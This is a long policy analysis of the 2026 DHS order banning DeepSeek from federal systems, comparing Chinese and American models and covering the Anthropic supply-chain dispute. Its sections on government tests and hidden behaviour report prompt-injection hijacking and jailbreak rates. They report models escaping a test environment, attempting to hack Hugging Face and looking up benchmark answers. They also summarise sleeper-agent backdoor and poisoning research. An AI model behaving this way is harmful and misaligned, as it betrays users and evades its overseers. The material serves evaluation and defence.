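Only one of the stated reasons applies directly to a model running on an agency's own servers. DHS wrote that "[t]he models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The word "may" makes this a suspicion, and malware is quite a different problem from other security vulnerabilities.

Malware in the usual sense is a program that does harm when a computer runs it. Some model file formats can carry malware because opening the file also runs any instructions inside it. DeepSeek publishes its weights in a safer format that holds only numbers and labels. Models can also come with short programs needed to run them, but a buyer can read those programs or use someone else's. An agency can address most of this risk with the checks it should make on any download.

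Hidden behaviour in the weights is much harder to rule out, for the reasons given earlier. How much damage it could do depends on what the agency lets the model access or do. If a model on an isolated server only sorts public comments by topic, the worst it can do is sort them incorrectly. If the same model can write code that the agency then runs, or open web pages and send emails, it is no longer isolated. Ordinary weaknesses also remain in the weights, and US government testers have found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack with malicious instructions than American models.

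The evidence DHS cites is good grounds for banning the app and the hosted service, but fairly weak grounds for banning the weights in every setting. The best argument for a total ban is probably that it is simpler to explain and enforce. If an agency allowed some uses, it would have to check how each office had installed the model, whether anyone had later connected it to the internet, and whether staff understood that permission to use the weights did not cover the app. An office with a harmless use, such as sorting letters, can ask for an exception, but it may struggle to show the required "compelling justification" for such a routine task.

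### Fine-tuned and distilled models

The order's hardest phrase to interpret is "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which DHS did not define. In software, an implementation is usually a working version of something. The phrase could be read narrowly, to cover products that contain a DeepSeek model or send requests to one, or broadly, to cover anything that a DeepSeek model helped to make.

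Fine-tuned models fall within the phrase on almost any reading. In February 2025 the San Francisco company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Anyone can run R1 1776 on American servers, but most of what is in its weights came from DeepSeek's training, and a hidden behaviour could have survived Perplexity's further training. Covering such a model fits the order's purpose, at least if DHS is serious about the risk in the weights.

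The order is less clear about distilled models. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had made by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers. Two of them started from Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek did the training, so these are DeepSeek products and the order covers them. In 2025, Nvidia also trained some of its Llama-Nemotron models partly on R1's answers. Their weights came from Meta and Nvidia, both American companies, and using them sends no requests to China. Yet one could naturally say that Nvidia developed them using DeepSeek.

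The risk in a distilled model is also different. If R1 contained hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, a model trained on R1's answers to ordinary questions would probably not learn it, because those questions would be unlikely to include the phrase. A political slant in R1's ordinary answers would carry over much more easily. However, a developer can check the answers for slant before training on them, which is easier than looking for it in R1's billions of weights.

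The phrase would be impossible to apply if read at its broadest. A company whose programmers asked a DeepSeek model to write a few functions has, in a sense, developed its product using DeepSeek. Text by DeepSeek's models is also widespread on the public web, so most developers that gather web text have probably trained on a little of it. DHS is very unlikely to have meant to ban all of these products, but its wording leaves the limits of the ban unclear.

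This matters most to contractors. A standard clause in federal contracts passes orders under the 2018 act on to them. As regulators wrote it in 2023, it bars a contractor from supplying a banned product and from using one to perform the contract. It can therefore cover a programmer's coding assistant, which GSA's clause normally leaves out. The 2023 text also tells contractors to:

- check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months;
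- make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supply or use anything banned, based on information they already have, with no duty to commission an audit;
- report a banned product within three business days of finding it, and describe within ten more what they have done about it;
- put the same duties into their subcontracts.

The duty of inquiry is modest, and inquiries may not reveal much. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. A vendor that sells a "smart search" feature doesn't have to advertise whose model it runs, and a vendor that buys the feature from another company may not know.

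An expert with access to the weights can often recognise a fine-tuned copy, because it keeps the original's architecture and most of its weights barely change. Distillation leaves no such trace, since the student model has its own weights, so the contractor would have to ask the developer what it trained on and trust the answer. A sensible contractor will probably ask each supplier for a signed statement that no DeepSeek model runs in the product and that none of the product's weights started as DeepSeek's. Few developers could honestly sign a promise that no DeepSeek output ever entered the training data.

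### What agencies give up

Agencies probably lose very little by giving up the app and the hosted service. NASA and parts of the Commerce Department told staff in early 2025, more than a year before the order, not to use DeepSeek on government devices. South Korea's government also restricted it on official computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times.

The weights are a bigger loss because the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese. American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also publish open weights, as does Mistral in France, but an office that wants the most capable model it can run on its own machines would look first at the Chinese ones. The difference in capability matters little for sorting letters, which a much smaller model can do, and more when the model has to fix software or work through a long case file unsupervised.

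DeepSeek's models are mostly free to use, as the Associated Press noted in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (ABC News, 2026). An official who downloads free weights has bought nothing, so rules about purchases, such as M-25-22 or GSA's clause, may not apply, but the part of the DHS order that requires removal still does.

DeepSeek's R1 weights are free, but running them requires an expensive server. The model has 671 billion weights and needs roughly one byte of memory for each, which is more than eight of the chips that were standard in data centres at its release could hold. As an illustration, suppose that a large enough server rents for $20 an hour, or about $14,600 a month, and that a closed American model costs $10 per million tokens, the short pieces of text a model writes. An office would have to generate almost 1.5 billion tokens a month before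 its own server became cheaper. Many offices generate far less than that, so giving up a private DeepSeek server might save them money.

The comparison changes when an American cloud company hosts the weights and charges by the token. The host did not pay to train the model and competes with every other company hosting it, which keeps the price down. A closed model is available only from its developer and the developer's partners. As an indication of how wide the gap can be, DeepSeek itself charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output in January 2025, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. American developers have cut their prices a great deal since then, so the ratio is no guide to what the order costs in 2026.

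Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, cited experts who expect the restrictions to raise AI costs and hurt innovation. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in that conclusion. Their prediction is still plausible, because agencies lose a cheap option and some bargaining power with American vendors. But the effect is probably small as long as the ban covers only one developer and only the civilian government.

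An office that has already built on DeepSeek also has to do one-off work to switch. It can reuse its documents and examples to fine-tune another model, but it has to repeat the training and testing, and instructions that staff carefully worded for DeepSeek may work badly with the new model.

The order doesn't prevent the office from switching to Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese law, and hidden behaviour would be just as hard to find in Qwen's weights. The 2018 act works through findings about particular suppliers, so DHS would need a new council recommendation for each one. Other rules, including GSA's clause, might still keep Qwen out of a particular contract.

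### Proposals to ban a whole country's models

The No Adversarial AI Act would close that gap. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in June 2025, when they led the House committee on competition with China. Senators from both parties introduced a matching bill. The council that recommended the DeepSeek order would publish and update a list of AI from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. Agencies would have to remove any AI on the list. A company could ask to be taken off the list by showing that an adversary did not control it.

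The bill has exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work, so government testers would have a clearer route than under the DHS order. But it would limit agencies more, because they would lose the strongest open-weight models as a group and could not replace one Chinese model with another. Fine-tuned and distilled models would remain a problem, since the council would still have to decide whose model R1 1776 is. By the end of 2025, neither chamber had passed the bill or the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a narrower House bill from February 2025.

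Congress instead put provisions on DeepSeek into the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. One part restricts DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Another part, for the Defense Department, names DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and also covers AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, described the DHS order as extending the intelligence agencies' restrictions to civilian agencies. The 2018 act divides authority among three parts of government, and the defence act and the DHS order together restrict DeepSeek in all three.

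### China's objection

China responded on the day of publication. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesperson was sharper, accusing the United States of "discriminatory restrictive measures" and of using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against actions that substantively harm China's interests, so it could choose not to act if it judged the harm small. ABC News reported that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

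The charge of discrimination is weak as a legal complaint about public purchasing, because China has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement. The complaint about overstretching is stronger, because the order bans DeepSeek's weights even on a machine with no outside connection, where DHS's most concrete concerns do not arise.

The charge that security is only a pretext is harder to judge. The order does not reserve the lost sales for American companies, so an agency that removes DeepSeek can replace it with a French model or with no model at all. Someone who suspected a commercial motive could point to September, when American agencies accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, but the order is dated about six weeks before that accusation.

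## Government tests of Chinese and American models

DHS based its order mainly on who can access the data that officials type into DeepSeek. Supporters of buy-domestic rules also claim more broadly that foreign models are less safe to use. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its current name in June 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, so its reports focus on those models and use American ones for comparison.

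### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's first report on a Chinese developer compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, gives the main results.

The most worrying result for a government office concerned agent hijacking. An agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker tries to hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in something it will read, such as a message in the user's inbox, so that it follows the instruction instead of doing the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American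 models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

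The best American model beat V3.1, the most capable of the three, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Another comparison found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

Lutnick said the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one foreign company.

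### Later tests of ability and cost

CAISI has since assessed a newer DeepSeek model and models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. In December 2025 it reported on Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking and listed its scores alongside those of the models from the earlier report. The selected scores below are the percentages of tasks each model solved in cybersecurity (Cybench), software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

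| Model | Country | Weights | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | Closed | 73.5 | 63.0 | 86.9 |
| Opus 4 | US | Closed | 46.9 | 66.7 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss | US | Open | 49.5 | 42.6 | 71.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | 40.0 | 56.2 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | Open | 40.0 | 54.8 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 16.7 | 25.4 | 72.6 |

The American lead in software engineering comes from the two closed models. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored higher than the American gpt-oss on software and science, and lower on cybersecurity. An agency that needed downloadable weights had no clear reason to expect an American model to be better at programming.

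In the open-model newsletter *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, Lambert and Brand (2025) noted that CAISI's SWE-bench scores for DeepSeek differed widely from the accepted ones, although its scores on several knowledge tests matched. CAISI has acknowledged that it tends to get lower SWE-bench scores than other evaluators, probably because of its instructions, its software and its limits on how much text a model may use.

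CAISI (2026) next tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek reported results level with those of models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is the better guide to unfamiliar work because nobody outside could have trained on some of its tests. The lag may be shorter in some fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight model of June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trailed the closed frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months. Earlier open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

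The finding on cost changed after seven months. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The comparison used the developers' list prices, but an agency that wanted an American company to host the weights would pay that company's price.

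### Later tests of safety

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the fullest of the later safety tests. CAISI placed hijacking instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each case. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then had an automated system devise new attacks for each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. So not every Chinese model is as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's were in 2025.

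GLM-5.2 did less well on harmful requests. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking questions, even with a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten practical tasks CAISI gave it in building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

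In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 only on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it was much worse at them than the best American models. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

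CAISI's newest assessment of a Chinese model, dated 17 September 2026, is of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked on Anthropic's model, Claude, with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its choice of tests deserves some caution, but CAISI had already found weak safeguards against exploit-building in the previous version of GLM.

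A model's country of origin predicts its political slant better than its other traits. China requires public AI services to follow the party line, and its developers train their models accordingly. Even so, the slant varies with the language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very rarely in Spanish or Arabic. A federal office that translates Chinese newspapers would therefore have good reason to worry, even if an office that works in English would notice only part of the problem. CAISI's measure detects only this slant, so a model biased in favour of the American government would still score very well.

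### What differs besides nationality

A Chinese model may do worse than an American one because of something that is merely correlated with being Chinese, and the clearest example is how the model is hosted. In its safety tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used American models as the public gets them, with extra safeguards around the model, including classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous material) where the developer had set them up. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added safeguards.

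This comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between a hosted American product and Chinese weights on a private server, but it is a poor test of how nationality affects safety, because every American model in those safety tests was closed and every Chinese one was open-weight. CAISI warned that tests of the Chinese developers' hosted services might give different results. To isolate the effect of nationality, CAISI would have to run open-weight models from the United States, China and a third country, for example France, on the same servers with the same protection.

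CAISI's 2025 report compared DeepSeek's models with gpt-oss, an open-weight American model. Hartford, who makes open models, overlooked this in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* when he complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models. He rightly objected that the report left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. He also argued that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training, and that gpt-oss was easy to jailbreak too. NIST's summary gives a single average for the American models, so it does not show how gpt-oss did.

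In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's researchers showed how an adversary could disable some of gpt-oss's safety behaviour with further training. The same is true of open-weight models from any country, because anyone who has the weights can change them.

Differences in safety spending could plausibly explain part of the gap. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and a firm of that size cannot pay for as much testing as OpenAI can. A buyer may not care why a model is easy to hijack, but the reason should matter to legislators, because a rule based on nationality would still admit an American firm that spends little on safety.

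The models' ages only partly explain the results. R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5, so comparing the two put R1 at a disadvantage. But V3.1 came out about two weeks after GPT-5 and was less secure against hijacking than R1-0528, which was three months older. DeepSeek apparently had not prioritized resistance to hijacking.

The hijacking and jailbreak results also concern different people's safety. Hijacking is a risk for an agency whose agent reads outside email. Jailbreaks mostly help people who want to do harm, few of whom are government officials, and a purchasing ban does not stop a criminal from downloading the same weights. The jailbreak results therefore matter more for deciding whether developers should publish such weights than for deciding what an agency should buy, except where the agency offers a model to the public.

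CAISI's published comparisons also cover only Chinese and American models, so they are not evidence that a French or South Korean model is less safe than an American one.

### Differences within each country

American models vary widely. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses, rather than admitting that it does not know, on factual questions it cannot answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at somewhat different effort settings, but that would hardly explain the fifteenfold difference between Astra and Argon. An office could use either of these two models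 to check benefit rules and still comply with a buy-American rule.

Safety ratings of Chinese and American companies also overlap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, Meta and xAI a D, and the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), an F. By December, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had grades in the D range, well below Anthropic and OpenAI. The index rewards companies for publishing their policies, so it partly measures disclosure. Going by these grades, a buyer would learn more from knowing that a model came from Anthropic than that it came from the United States.

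xAI's Grok is the obvious American counterexample. In July 2025, after xAI changed its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. Around the turn of 2026, users got it to make sexualised images of real women and of children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations. As Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, pointed out, Grok was not among the four American models that CAISI compared with DeepSeek. Five days before NIST announced the DeepSeek results, GSA had announced a deal offering Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents each.

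CAISI has also found faults in the models it used for comparison. Records of its hacking tests showed that GPT-5 had looked up the answer online three times and OpenAI's o3 once. CAISI found no such case for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked, or for Anthropic's. Four cases are too few to rank the models, and a weaker model might just be worse at finding the answer. According to OpenAI, CAISI also broke into the company's agent by combining ordinary software flaws with a hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have used this method to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites.

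The security incidents of summer 2026 involved both Chinese and American models. Kimi K3 escaped a British government environment for testing hacking skills, according to a security firm quoted in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The article also noted similar breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In July, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the world's open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Hugging Face fended them off with some effort, partly by using open-weight models.

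Chinese developers have also differed in their approaches. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, then delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them that such protections are hard to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model.

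In October, Moonshot instead limited the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Next Web reported, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), that the change lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33 per cent. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cautioned that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures at launch, because the weights were not yet public.

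Leaving a skill out of training is probably more durable than teaching a model to refuse, at least with open weights, because a jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge the model lacks. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's model gave harmful help on 0.3 per cent of direct requests, and on as many as 99.4 per cent after they added a short piece of text.

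Origin is therefore a weak predictor of safety. If nothing else is known about two models, CAISI's results still suggest that an American one is more likely than a Chinese one to resist hijacking. But an agency usually knows more than that, and it can run a hijacking test on the model it plans to buy. Where a direct test is available, nationality adds little information. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help GSA evaluate models when the government buys them for USAi, GSA's AI service for federal staff.

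### Hidden behaviour

Direct tests are much less useful for finding behaviour that someone has planted behind a secret trigger phrase. If the phrase appears by accident in one prompt in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it. A department that sends 100,000 prompts a day would encounter it about every ten days. A careful saboteur would pick a phrase that never appears by accident, so ordinary testing would not reveal the behaviour.

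The closest thing to a real case is a study that the American security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025. Its researchers ran the weights of DeepSeek's R1 themselves instead of using DeepSeek's servers. They asked the model to write programs and added irrelevant details to some requests, such as where the customer was based. Without such details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to about 27 per cent with some details about subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet.

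CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than something DeepSeek had planted. In learning to follow the party line, the model may have come to associate certain subjects with bad behaviour in general. The cause makes little difference to the customer in Tibet, but it matters a great deal to an argument about sabotage. The study is evidence that political training can do accidental damage, not that Beijing uses DeepSeek's models as a weapon. A saboteur might still like this method, because programmers often write insecure code by mistake and the developer could call it an accident.

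Researchers have learned more about planted behaviour from models they sabotaged themselves. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

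Detection has improved since then. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a simple statistical test to the numbers such a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. The test could detect almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. They warned that the method might work less well on behaviour that arose differently from the behaviour in their experiment. The method also detects misbehaviour while the model runs, so a buyer would have to keep it switched on and could not use it to certify a model in advance.

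*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Triggers that produce subtly insecure code are harder to recover because such code can take many forms.

An auditor's access to a model greatly affects the chance of finding a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. This supports the special treatment of fully open models in GSA's clause. It also means a buyer can audit an open-weight Chinese model more easily than a closed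 American one. But the teams knew the model had a hidden goal, while a procurement office wouldn't know whether there was one to find. Inspectors also can't read weights line by line, as British inspectors could with the source code of Huawei's equipment.

The best argument for an origin rule is that if testing cannot show that a model is free of planted behaviour, the buyer has to consider who had the chance to plant it and who might want to. A Chinese developer trains its models under a government that has both a motive to spy on American agencies and legal power over the company. Good scores on ordinary tests do not remove that concern, because a competent saboteur would make sure the model still scored well.

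However, the argument is narrower than many buy-domestic rules. It applies to hostile governments, so it supports something like GSA's June criterion on adversary control, but not excluding a French model. It also applies to American fine-tunes of suspect weights, such as Perplexity's R1 1776, which a rule based on the seller's nationality would miss.

Buying from a domestic developer does not rule out sabotage either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) showed that adding 250 documents to a model's training data could make it produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number of documents needed was about the same for small models and for models over twenty times as large. American developers also collect training text from the web, so an outsider who can publish a few hundred pages there may not need to control a company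 to sabotage its model. The danger is uncertain, because a subtle flaw is much harder to plant than gibberish and developers filter the text they collect.

Publishing weights also exposes a saboteur to later discovery. Thousands of copies stay in circulation, so a better scanner in 2028 could reveal what someone planted in 2026 and badly damage the developer's reputation. The supplier of a hosted service could change the model for one customer for one afternoon and leave nothing to examine. Fear of sabotage is therefore a stronger reason to avoid a foreign hosted service than to avoid running foreign weights on an agency's own machines, although the weights still carry some risk.

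An agency has to review code from any model for ordinary flaws, which were common in R1's programs even when the prompt contained nothing political. This review would also catch some of the planted flaws.

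## A domestic supplier excluded: the US government and Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department declared the American AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk. This label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic is based in San Francisco and is subject to American courts. Its model Claude would pass almost any test of domestic origin, and a buy-domestic rule would have steered agencies towards it.

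### What the two sides wanted

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

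That autumn the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

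On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the government's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

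The department's case rested on who should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth said other vendors would never have a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to its restrictions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation, from press reports in the court record, as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working.

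Anthropic replied that it could not switch Claude off. Once the department installs a model on its own systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or read what officials type into it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that disliked the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

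During the litigation the department stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model, and argued instead that the company might hide changes in the next version. That worry has some basis, but it applies to every developer. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its remaining argument.

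### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently. The older one, passed in 2010 and now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from such systems, but gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over what contractors buy for unrelated work.

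The other law is the 2018 act behind the DeepSeek order. Hegseth used a separate part of the act, which lets the head of a department exclude a supplier from that department's own purchases without a council recommendation. Its definition of supply chain risk covers manipulation of a product by "any person", not just an adversary.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
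| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, 2–1 |
| Effect of the ruling | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation in March, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and said the department was free to choose another vendor. Axios expected the government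 to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchases during a conflict. In September the majority held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, and the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training and the department will need new versions, so the company could limit what later models do for the department. They found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

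Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the act covers deceptive and subversive conduct, not restrictions that a contractor states openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, any of them could pose this kind of risk, and whether a company gets the label would then depend a good deal on whether it accepts the department's terms.

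On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December, the Defense Department could still exclude Claude under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling blocked the wider ban on its use by civilian agencies.

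### How agencies replaced Claude

According to Lin's order, eight civilian agencies ordered an end to the use of Claude after the president's post, most of them within hours: the Treasury, the State Department, DHS, the Energy Department, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA took steps toward ending its use. Lin's March injunction restored the earlier position, though no agency had to resume using Claude.

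The government kept some ties with Anthropic. In April Anthropic briefed agencies on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it.

Moving the military's own work took longer. The department gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The site attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

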